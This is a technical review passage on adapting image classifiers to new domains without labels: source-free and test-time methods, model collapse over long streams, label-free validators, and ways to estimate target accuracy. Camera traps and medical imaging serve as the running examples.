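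Tang and colleagues' 2026 method starts from a trained source model and alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the numerical representation of CLIP's prompts so that CLIP's predictions share more information with those of the model being adapted. It then trains that model on a randomly weighted average of both sets of predictions. Training concentrates on ambiguous pictures, which a confidence threshold would leave out, and the loss favours the two most likely classes because the top one may be wrong.

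| Target accuracy | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| CLIP without adaptation | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| Best compared method without CLIP | 80.3% | 89.6% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 84.5% | 90.5% |

On Office-Home, CLIP alone accounts for 17 of the 25 points between the source-only model and the final result. On VisDA-2017, the method gained less than a point over the best method without CLIP. The pseudo-labels did improve. On the two transfers between art and clip art, 87.2% of the confident ones were right, compared with 45.8% for the source-only model.

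Using CLIP can also lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues used CLIP's image network as the feature extractor in older methods. For one method, TPDS, this raised accuracy on Office-Home from 73.5% to 79.7% but lowered it on VisDA-2017 from 87.6% to 78.0%, where accuracy on knives fell from 96.3% to 12.3%.

These benchmarks suit CLIP well because pictures of household objects and clip art are common on the web. Its training data probably contains far fewer infrared pictures of ocelots, and an obscure or ambiguous species name gives it little to compare a picture with. CLIP also relies on backgrounds, as the test with people in front of the wrong scenery showed. If CLIP and the source model both associate scrub with "coyote", they will agree on the wrong label, and averaging their predictions will only make that label look more certain. Adjusting the prompts doesn't prevent this, because the models'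 predictions share just as much information when both make the same mistakes as when both are right.

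## Adapting a deployed model without its training data

DANN compares source images with target images throughout training, and ordinary self-training keeps the source labels in its loss. But a hospital that buys a pneumonia detector may receive only the network. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, point out that source images can contain private information, such as patient records, and are inefficient to send. The source images of VisDA-2017 take up 7.9 gigabytes, while a model trained on them takes up 0.17. Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas (2026), in *TestMate*, add that whoever collected the images may own them and refuse to share them.

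Without the source images, the hospital cannot calculate importance weights for them or measure how much its own X-rays differ from them. It also cannot check whether an update has made the model misclassify cases it used to get right. The model's parameters are the only remaining record of the source domain, and adaptation overwrites some of them.

In source-free adaptation, a hospital first collects unlabelled X-rays and can train the model on them as often as it likes. In test-time adaptation, the model must label each batch as it arrives, and any update uses only the images received so far.

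### Fitting new features to an old final layer

Source hypothesis transfer (SHOT), a method by Liang and colleagues, freezes the final layer and trains only the feature extractor φ on the target images. The frozen layer's weights still determine which features count as "fox" and which as "coyote". On source images, this layer usually gave nearly all the probability to one class. It would do the same on target images if their features came to resemble the source features, so SHOT trains φ to make the layer's predictions on target images concentrate on one class in this way.

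Let p_k(x) be the probability that the model gives class k for image x, and p̄_k the average of this probability over the m target images. SHOT lowers the sum of

L_ent = −(1/m) Σ_j Σ_k p_k(x_j) log p_k(x_j)

L_div = Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

L_ent is the average *entropy* of the predictions, which is zero when the model gives all the probability to one class for every picture. L_div is lowest when all classes have the same average probability, so minimizing it spreads the predictions across the classes.

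A confident prediction can still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a picture from the second of five classes, for which the model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the entropy may push the first probability to 1. SHOT therefore also computes pseudo-labels from the target features. It averages the features for each class, weighting each picture by its predicted probability for that class:

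c_k = Σ_j p_k(x_j) φ(x_j) / Σ_j p_k(x_j)

Each picture gets the label of the class whose average features are closest to its own. SHOT then recomputes the averages from these labels and reassigns the labels. A picture that the model misclassified can get the right label this way if its features lie among those of other pictures from its true class.

| Target accuracy | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
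|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| L_ent alone | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| L_ent and L_div | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| L_ent, L_div and pseudo-labels | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, training for confidence alone made the model less accurate than no adaptation, but adding the spreading term made it ten points more accurate than no adaptation. SHOT also beat CDAN, which had access to the source images and reached 65.8%. But Liang and colleagues trained their source model more carefully, so it started at 60.2%, while the plain network in their comparison started at 46.1%. Some of SHOT's lead over CDAN probably comes from that better start. Adaptation also made some classes less accurate, which the averages don't show. On VisDA-2017, accuracy on trucks rose from 8% to 58%, but accuracy on cars fell from 68% to 57%.

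The benchmark results depend on a fairly even mix of classes. Suppose 90% of the pictures from a new camera are empty and 10% show an animal. A model that labels every picture correctly and with certainty has L_ent = 0 and L_div = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33. A model that reports animals in half of the pictures with certainty also has L_ent = 0, but its L_div is −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The second model has the lower loss although it mislabels at least 40% of the pictures. Perfect feature alignment produced the same 40% error with unequal classes, and here too nothing in the unlabelled pictures corrects it.

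Liang and colleagues recognise the problem for targets that lack some of the source classes, and in that case they drop L_div and ignore any class average based on very few pictures. With 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes in the target, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 79.3%. An agency could do the same if it knew that its new site had a very uneven mix of species, but it would lose the term that made the method work on the full Office-Home collection.

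### Replacing the stored means and variances

SHOT makes up to 15 passes through a collection of target images. A much cheaper correction changes only the *batch normalisation* layers, which many convolutional networks contain. For each channel, meaning one of the features inside the network, such a layer computes

z → γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. The layer stores long-run averages of μ and σ, which it normally uses after deployment. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces these stored values with the μ and σ of each batch of target images, without any further training.

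For example, a channel might have mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on images from the old cameras, and mean 14 and standard deviation 6 on images from the new ones. With the stored values, a reading of 20 becomes (20 − 10)/2 = 5, far outside the range that later layers handled in training. With the new values, it becomes (20 − 14)/6 = 1. The correction resembles CORAL's, but it treats each channel separately and applies at every normalisation layer.

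Using new batch statistics works well when the new domain changes all pictures in the same way. A standard test is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other artificial damage to ImageNet pictures. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that new batch statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the most severe damage from 18.0% to 31.4%. On DomainNet-126, where the network was trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of picture, such as sketches, accuracy went from 54.7% to 54.4%. Sketches differ from photographs in more than the average and spread of each channel, which are all that new batch statistics adjust.

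Those figures come from batches of 64 images. With batches of 10, the estimates of μ and σ are noisier, and accuracy was 26.9% on ImageNet-C and 49.6% on DomainNet-126, well below the unadapted model's accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) also reports that performance held up with batches as small as 32 but dropped sharply with smaller ones.

A camera trap creates a different problem, because it can fill a whole batch with one species. Suppose a channel responds to ear shape, with values near 1 for foxes and near −1 for coyotes. If the source pictures contained equal numbers of both, the stored mean is 0 and the stored standard deviation is about 1. A batch of 64 fox pictures has a mean of about 1, so subtracting that mean moves the values to around 0, halfway between the two species. Dividing by the batch's small standard deviation then magnifies chance differences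 between foxes. In a real network, normalization removes only part of the signal, because the mean also covers all positions in the pictures and many channels contribute to the decision. But it removes what all the pictures have in common, including the species.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identifies batch normalisation as a crucial cause of failures with small batches, mixed shifts and streams in which classes arrive unevenly. Adaptation was more stable with group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics from one image at a time. Sójka and colleagues tested adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and found that the methods did worse the more strongly the images were sorted by class. An agency could mix images from many cameras and dates in each batch, but this would delay predictions and average over cameras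 with different lighting.

### Lowering the entropy of each batch

Tent, short for "test entropy", goes one step further. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recompute μ and σ for each batch and also train γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Every other weight stays fixed. For each incoming batch, Tent

1. computes μ and σ in every normalisation layer and predicts the labels;
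2. calculates H, the average entropy of those predictions;
3. adjusts the scales and shifts to lower H.

With learning rate η, the last step is

γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

The adjustment comes after the predictions, so it affects only the next batch.

Wang and colleagues justify minimizing entropy by showing that predictions with lower entropy are more often correct, at least on damaged pictures from CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all levels of damage, the error was 49.9% with new batch statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. Entropy is a poor guide when most of the predictions are wrong to begin with, as in the hard transfer from MNIST digits to photographed house numbers. The source-only model got 71.3% of the house numbers wrong and Tent raised this to 79.8%, while a method that trained on both domains together lowered it to 38.7%.

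Entropy can also fall without the model improving. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of foxes and coyotes, and the model gives each animal's correct species a probability of 0.9. The average entropy is 0.33. If the model instead calls every animal a fox with probability 0.999, the entropy is 0.008 and half its labels are wrong. Changing the scales and shifts for a whole batch at once makes it harder to push each picture separately towards its current predicted label, but predicting "fox" for everything still gives almost no loss.

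Models can collapse in practice to predicting a single class as they adapt. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* traces some collapses to noisy pictures that produce large gradients. Its method, SAR, skips these pictures and looks for weights where a small change barely affects the loss. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that models still collapse to one class, especially when the shift is severe. SHOT's spreading term penalises this collapse, but it also penalises correct predictions for a camera that photographs almost only foxes.

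### Collapse over long streams

Early studies of Tent adapted the model to one kind of damage at a time and then started again from the original weights, but a deployed camera runs for months. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of long-term adaptation called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). It applies two kinds of damage to each ImageNet picture and gradually weakens one while strengthening the other, as fog might turn to rain. Each run has 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the usual test. Press and colleagues also kept the difficulty constant within a run, choosing the damage so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would get about 34%, 17% or 2% of the pictures right. A fall in accuracy over time therefore reflects a change in the model rather than harder pictures.

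They say that a model has *collapsed* when its accuracy drops below that of the unadapted one.

| Average accuracy on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

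ETA lowers entropy as Tent does but skips images whose predictions are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. RDumb uses a loss like ETA's and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. On the medium test, ETA scored 1.1% and RDumb 38.9%, so the resets account for nearly all of the difference. EATA was the only earlier training method that avoided collapse with a ResNet-50, but it collapsed with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on the medium test against 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

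Rewarding a model for spreading its predictions evenly over the classes did not prevent collapse either. Like SHOT, SLR uses this reward and keeps the final layer frozen. When Press and colleagues tested SLR, its average accuracy was below the unadapted model's on all three tests.

Resetting works because it limits how many errors can build up, but the interval has to suit the data stream. Press and colleagues chose 1,000 batches by testing on held-out types of image corruption. At 64 images per batch, that interval would cover 64,000 images, or roughly a hundred cameras in the WILDS camera-trap collection, which has about 630 images per camera. Resetting at each new camera might make more sense there, although a few hundred images may be too few for the model to improve much before the next reset.

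### Teachers that drift and teachers that do not

CoTTA tries to avoid collapse by using two copies of the network. A *student* learns from the predictions of a *teacher*, whose weights follow the student's slowly:

θ_teacher ← r · θ_teacher + (1 − r) · θ_student

The usual value of r is 0.999, but Sójka and colleagues show why this only delays the buildup of errors. After n updates, the original weights make up a share rⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, including their mistakes, so the teacher produces worse labels and the student learns more mistakes from them.

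Their remedy is to set r = 1, so that the teacher never changes. The student does not merely copy the teacher, because the two networks receive different versions of each picture, for example one heavily distorted and one clean, and the student has to give consistent predictions across them. In most of the experiments, the student ended up more accurate than its teacher.

Sójka and colleagues tested this on five long streams. One was CCC, and the others repeated a standard test 20 times. AdaContrast also uses a slowly changing teacher, and it trains the student to produce similar features for two distorted versions of the same picture.

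| Average accuracy over five long streams | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| New batch statistics only | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| Tent | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| AdaContrast | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaContrast with a frozen teacher | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| RDumb | 53.3% | 46.2% |

Across four methods, five streams and two batch sizes, the original versions ended at least one point below the unadapted source model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with three cases when the teachers were frozen. In most experiments with the original versions, the share of pictures that the source model labelled correctly but the adapted model got wrong kept rising. When the teachers were frozen, it stayed level.

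The frozen teacher prevents most collapses, but it does not make these methods clearly worthwhile. With batches of 64, three of the four scored slightly below new batch statistics alone, which need no training, and RDumb, published three years earlier, had the best average. A frozen teacher can also harm a method that was doing well. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues expect that CoTTA would eventually collapse there on a long enough stream, because it kept misclassifying more of the images that the source model had labelled correctly.

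Gains were smaller for networks without batch normalisation. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, the best of the eight teacher-student variants raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 43.5%, even though Sójka and colleagues used target labels to choose the learning rate. Much of the early success of test-time adaptation may therefore have come from correcting the batch statistics of older networks.

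### How test conditions decide the result

A user with no labels has to choose the learning rate in advance. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reported that results depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and that well-tuned simple methods could match complicated ones. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered CoTTA's accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 4.1%, and lowered the accuracy of the version with a frozen teacher from 35.4% to 25.7%.

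In 2023, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that proved the lower bound for alignment) published a benchmark of pitfalls in test-time adaptation. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) cites it and three other studies for the finding that small batches, uneven classes, pictures that arrive in related groups and realistic ways of choosing a model can change or reverse the benefit of adaptation. Camera traps meet at least two of these conditions, since they photograph the same animal in bursts and some species are rare. *Adapt in the Wild* similarly argues that strong results often come from tests on shuffled pictures with a single type of shift.

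Later work has confirmed how much depends on the settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) chose settings without using test labels and found that only the method that returns to the original weights at every step was robust to the choice. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) studied medical image segmentation, where a model outlines organs or lesions. Entropy and consistency, the usual substitutes for labels, fluctuated so much that performance was unstable across medical centres.

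Software could decide for each batch whether to adapt the model, reset it or do nothing. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* shows that no rule can choose reliably between two deployments that look identical in the unlabelled evidence but call for different actions. Suppose a wildlife camera's model labels 95% of a week's pictures "fox" with high confidence. The camera may be next to a den, and the model should be left alone, or the model may be collapsing and need a reset. Richer evidence, such as the features of the pictures or the order in which they arrived, could separate these two cases, but other pairs of cases will still need labels to tell them apart.

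### CLIP as a guide

Tang and colleagues' method also needs no source images. It alternates between tuning CLIP's prompts and training the source model with CLIP's guidance. The table shows how it compared with unmodified CLIP in their tests. CLIP's figure for DomainNet-126 is calculated from the improvement they report.

| Target accuracy | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
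| SHOT | 71.9% | 82.7% | 68.1% |
| CLIP, unadapted | 76.1% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| SHOT with CLIP's image network | 79.5% | 85.2% | 76.6% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 84.5% | 90.5% | 81.9% |

Unadapted CLIP, which needs only the class names, did at least as well as SHOT on all three collections. Even when an older source-free method beats its source model by ten or thirty points, using a newer model without adaptation may therefore be the better choice. SHOT with CLIP's image network scored 0.3 to 3.4 points higher than CLIP alone. Tang and colleagues' method scored 5.6 to 8.4 points higher than CLIP alone, and 13.0 points higher on Office-31.

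Averaging the two models' predictions is simpler and requires no training. Tang and colleagues tried this with CLIP's weight set from zero to one, and no mixture was more accurate than their adapted model. The adaptation therefore adds something that neither model's original predictions contain. It also produces an ordinary ResNet that can classify new pictures without CLIP. Before relying on CLIP for infrared pictures of ocelots, an agency would need a few labels to measure CLIP's accuracy on them.

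CLIP's guidance does not stop the model from forgetting. Tang and colleagues adapted an Office-Home model from art to clip art, then to product pictures, then to real-world photographs. Its accuracy on art fell from 92.6% to 79.5% after the first step and was 77.8% at the end. An agency that still uses its old cameras should keep a copy of the original model for them.

Adapting a model over many passes with CLIP's help is also too slow for a live stream. Fotiou and colleagues therefore use a much smaller guide model for segmenting street scenes. The guide outlines objects without classifying them, and their method corrects the main model's labels within each outline. The standard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 36.7 to 39.6, compared with 37.2 for Tent. Because the method does not change the main model's weights, the model cannot forget its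 earlier training or collapse over a long stream. The guide cannot be scored this way on its own because it does not predict classes.

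## Checking and choosing an adapted model without target labels

Every adaptation method adds choices that the user must make without target labels. A DANN user must set the alignment weight α and decide when to stop training, because target accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose a hospital tries nine methods with three settings each and saves 50 *checkpoints* (snapshots of the network's weights) during every run. It then has 1,350 candidate models and no labelled X-rays of its own to test them on.

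Researchers who work with benchmarks have target labels, and most use them to pick the model they report, a practice usually called *oracle selection*. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with published code, 33 used target labels for at least part of the selection. Six papers claimed to use one of three specialised validators that need no target labels, but the code for five used the labels anyway, and the code for the sixth used a different validator.

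Oracle selection gives the accuracy of the best model in the pool, which a user has no way of picking out. (WILDS is stricter, since its developers tune on labelled pictures from cameras outside the test set, but an agency may not have such pictures either.)

### How each validator can go wrong

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source images. It works when the same models do best in both domains, as happens when target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy. But it ranks the background classifier, which scored 95% at the old cameras, above the animal classifier, which scored 90%. It can also rank the unadapted model above adapted ones, because adaptation often lowers source accuracy.

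*Importance-weighted validation* measures the error on held-out source images after reweighting them to match the mix of target images. As in training, a few images can dominate the average. Deep embedded validation (DEV) estimates the weights, W, from the model's features. Since the weights should average 1, DEV adjusts the weighted loss, L, by the difference between their actual average and 1, multiplied by Cov(L, W)/Var(W). If the weights hardly vary, Var(W) is close to zero and the score can become enormous.

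DEV can also fail when the weights are perfectly stable. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source and target features match exactly, but the labels are reversed in the target. Every weight is 1, so DEV's estimate equals the source error, which is zero, even though the model misclassifies every target image.

*Prediction entropy* gives better scores to models that are confident about the target images, including a model that confidently gives them all the same label. The information maximisation (IM) validator, like SHOT, also rewards using all the classes, so it can give a better score to a model that predicts too many animals at a camera with mostly empty frames.

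*Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) compares each target image's features with those of all other target images, converts the similarities into probabilities and calculates their entropy. The score is the average entropy over all target images. It is high when images have many close neighbours, as they do when the features form tight groups. With 1,000 images in ten tight groups of 100, each image has 99 close neighbours, and the score is about ln 99 ≈ 4.6. If the network gives all 1,000 images the same features, each has 999 close neighbours and the score rises to ln 999 ≈ 6.9, although the model can no longer tell classes apart.

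### The Reality Check

Musgrave and colleagues also ran their own comparison of methods from 20 papers and a few simple baselines. They used 19 transfers: six in Office-31, twelve in Office-Home and one from MNIST to MNIST-M. They tested each method with 100 random settings per transfer and reported accuracy on target images held out of training.

Even under oracle selection, the methods differed less than their papers suggested. Papers from 2021 had reported leads over DANN that averaged 20.3 points on the Office-Home transfer where the average lead was largest. With equal tuning, the largest lead was 7.9 points. Averaged over Office-Home, the source-only model reached 62.6%, DANN 65.7% and the best method, minimum class confusion (MCC), 69.8%. Seven of the 29 variants did worse than the source-only model even though their settings were chosen using the target labels. The method STAR had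 the lowest Office-Home average, 56.2%, but reached 95.0% on MNIST-M, where MCC reached 63.1%.

On 11 of the transfers, Musgrave and colleagues then used three validators to choose among all checkpoints from all methods. They repeated this after discarding every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. The averages over the 11 transfers were as follows.

| Validator | Target accuracy, all models | Target accuracy, high source accuracy only |
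|---|---|---|
| IM | 68.2% | 68.7% |
| DEV | 3.1% | 67.5% |
| SND | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Oracle selection gave about 82% accuracy. The source-only models averaged about 71.5% on the same transfers, measured on a different part of the target data, so a user who trusted any of these validators would probably have done better not to adapt at all. SND picked models that did no better than guessing, as one would expect if it rewards collapsed features. Choosing the lowest SND score instead of the highest raised the average to 63.8% among models with high source accuracy.

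Choosing settings for one fixed method was sometimes easier. With settings chosen using DEV, MCC scored 3.3 points lower than with oracle selection, but another method, GVB, scored 16.0 points lower.

### A ranking of validators

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) scored a million checkpoints from ten methods and 31 transfers. They ranked validators by how well their scores followed target accuracy. They gave more weight to checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy because an ordinary rank correlation can be almost perfect even if the top-scoring checkpoint, the one a user would deploy, is useless.

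Source accuracy was the best validator on average for Office-31 and Office-Home, and for six of the ten methods. SND was consistently the worst. A modified version of DEV did better than the original on those two collections. The modified version divides the image weights by the largest one, then shifts them so that they average 1, which means no image can count more than twice as much as the average. This change also makes DEV behave more like plain source accuracy, which may explain why it did well on the same collections.

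Source accuracy can fail seriously as a selection criterion despite its good ranking. When Musgrave and colleagues used it to select DANN models for the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, it ranked the source-only model above the adapted ones. The resulting accuracy was therefore 57.6%, exactly that of the source-only model, while oracle selection gave 92.2%. On DomainNet-126, the same problem left six of the ten methods with practically no gain on any transfer.

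MCC did much better with a new validator called ClassAMI, which clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted labels. The selected models averaged 68.6%, only 2.3 points below the oracle. They beat the source-only model on all 30 transfers between object collections, but not on MNIST-M, where they reached 49.9%. This is the study's best evidence that choosing models without target labels can work. However, Musgrave and colleagues used target labels from these same transfers to identify MCC and ClassAMI as a good combination, and its failure on MNIST-M suggests that the combination may not work as well on other data.

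### Choosing between methods for medical images

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, combine validators instead of trusting one. They trained nine adaptation methods per transfer with three settings each and saved 50 checkpoints per run, which gave the 1,350 candidates of the earlier example. Their procedure has three steps:

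1. Within each method, find the checkpoint that each of 13 validators scores highest. This gives 117 nominations, some of them for the same checkpoint.
2. For each target image, average the class probabilities from the nominated checkpoints and take the most probable class as a provisional label.
3. From all 1,350 checkpoints, choose the one that agrees best with the provisional labels, counting each class equally.

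The tests covered five transfers between collections of brain scans, where the task was to recognise Alzheimer's disease, and two between collections of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients.

| Selection | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | All seven transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 79.9% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
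| Loss on source images | 82.5% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DEV | 83.6% | 74.1% | 80.9% |
| Modified DEV | 83.3% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 84.1% | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Agreement with the nominated checkpoints | 85.6% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 86.7% | 90.8% |

The full procedure had the best result of any label-free validator on five of the seven transfers. When Xiong and colleagues averaged all the checkpoints and used no validators to build the provisional labels, it kept half of its three-point lead over the modified DEV, so much of the benefit comes from following the consensus. The lead persisted when they used random subsets of the methods or only a tenth of the checkpoints. However, running several methods to choose from takes a lot of computing time. One run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours, so 27 runs would take roughly 160 to 400 hours on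 one graphics processor.

Following the consensus works only if the consensus is good, because a model that corrects a mistake in the provisional labels scores lower. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of 11 transfers, used the averaged predictions of the nominated checkpoints directly as a classifier. On one X-ray transfer, this classifier had a balanced accuracy of 55.1%, barely better than guessing, while the best single validator selected a model with 74.9%. The seven-transfer study included only the opposite direction of this transfer, where the consensus was much better.

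The broader study also found no dependable validator among the 13. For example, the correlation between source loss and target accuracy was 0.68 on one brain-scan transfer and 0.07 on one X-ray transfer. Using the best validator for each of the 11 transfers gave an average accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 84.5% for the oracle, and identifying those validators required target labels.

Part of the oracle's lead is probably luck. The brain-scan test sets held around 100 patients, and in ADNI-3, one of the target collections, only about 17 of them had Alzheimer's disease. One more correct diagnosis among those patients raises balanced accuracy by about three points, so the highest of 1,350 scores on such a small set will overstate how well that model would do on new patients. Luck matters much less for the larger X-ray collections, but the oracle still beat the consensus method by 7.6 points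 when the target was a collection of children's X-rays.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A validator only has to rank the candidates, but the hospital also needs to know whether the chosen model is good enough to use. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares several estimates of target accuracy. The simplest is *average confidence*, the mean of the highest class probability over the target images. *Difference of confidences* is the source accuracy minus the drop in average confidence from source to target.

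Their own method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), finds the confidence threshold t for which

share of source images with confidence below t = source error

and then uses the share of target images below t as the estimate of the target error. Suppose a model gets eight of ten held-out source pictures right and has these confidences:

| Pictures | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 |
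| Target | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52 |

The source error is 20%, so two source pictures must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 0.70 achieves this. They need not be the two the model got wrong. Five target pictures fall below 0.70, so ATC gives an estimated target accuracy of 50%. Average confidence on the target pictures gives an estimate of 75%. That average is 11 points lower than on the source pictures, so difference of confidences gives 80% − 11% = 69%.

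Another approach is to train two networks on the same source images from different random starting points, then use the share of target images on which they disagree as the estimated error. If they disagree on 120 of 1,000 target images, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

Garg and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change of data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
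|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to re-collected and similar test sets | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| MNIST to other digit collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but an average error of 11 points is too large for many decisions. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every classifier and every shift. If one could estimate the accuracy of any classifier, one could find the correct labels by changing the classifier's label for a group of pictures and seeing whether the estimate rose. So estimating accuracy in general requires assumptions as strong as those needed to find the best classifier.

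### A bound from disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic for the hospital that relies on it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore aim for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the *critic* g, to agree with the model h on source images and disagree with it on target images. The critic is a linear classifier that uses h's features or its class scores. The difference between the two disagreement rates is

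Δ(h, g) = P_T(h ≠ g) − P_S(h ≠ g)

If the critic's labels were the correct ones, h's error would rise by exactly this amount from source to target. The bound assumes that the true labels are no worse for h than the critic's. With probability 1 − δ,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + Δ(h, g) + √[ (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ]

where n and m are the numbers of held-out source and target images, and the first two terms on the right are measured on those images. Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 30% of target images. With 10,000 images from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034, so the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.034 ≈ 36%. The corresponding term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound was about 4, because that bound had to hold for every classifier in a set, whereas this one covers only h.

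Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, the true error exceeded it in only 1.1% of cases, while ATC overestimated accuracy in 70%. But the bound differed from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 for ATC's estimate.

For DANN and CDAN, however, the bound failed in 25% of cases. When Δ is large, the critic g disagrees with the classifier h much more often on target images than on source images, so their disagreement helps tell the domains apart. Adversarial training removes the features that would make such a critic possible, whether or not the model has become more accurate. The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an unsuitable training loss can make the estimated discrepancy too small and the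 bound invalid.

### A confident shortcut

At the site where foxes live in scrub, the background classifier is right for only 10% of pictures but can still be about 95% confident in every prediction. If the mix of backgrounds has not changed, its confidences have the same distribution at both sites, so average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC all estimate its accuracy at about 95%. If two networks have learned the same background rule, they agree on every picture, and the two-model estimate is 100%. The model would also score well on entropy and ClassAMI, because its predictions are confident and match the clusters formed by the backgrounds.

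The critic works better if the features still contain information about the animal. A critic that uses the animal disagrees with the background classifier on 14% of pictures at the old cameras and 82% at the new site, so the error limit is 0.05 + (0.82 − 0.14) = 0.73, or 73%, before the sampling term. This is below the true error of 90%, but it would stop the agency from trusting the model. If the features contain only information about the background, the critic has no other signal to use, and the check gives no warning.

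ATC can work when a network uses both the shortcut and the object, as real networks often do. Garg and colleagues analyse a classifier with one reliable and one spurious feature. They prove that ATC stays accurate as the spurious correlation changes, provided that the classifier gives the reliable feature some weight and that this feature's distribution stays the same. When the two features conflict, the classifier becomes less confident, so its confidence on the images it gets wrong tends to fall below the threshold. An agency cannot tell from confidence alone whether its model behaves like this or like the background classifier.

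### Labelling a small random sample

A small labelled sample from the target settles the matter without any assumption about the shift. Suppose an expert labels 200 randomly chosen target pictures and the model got 160 of them right. The 95% interval for its accuracy is

0.80 ± 1.96 · √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

or about 74% to 86%. Halving the width would take 800 labels. The background classifier would get only about 20 of the 200 right, so even 20 labels would probably have exposed it. The sample does have to be random, though, and 200 frames from a few bursts tell the agency much less than 200 from different bursts and cameras.

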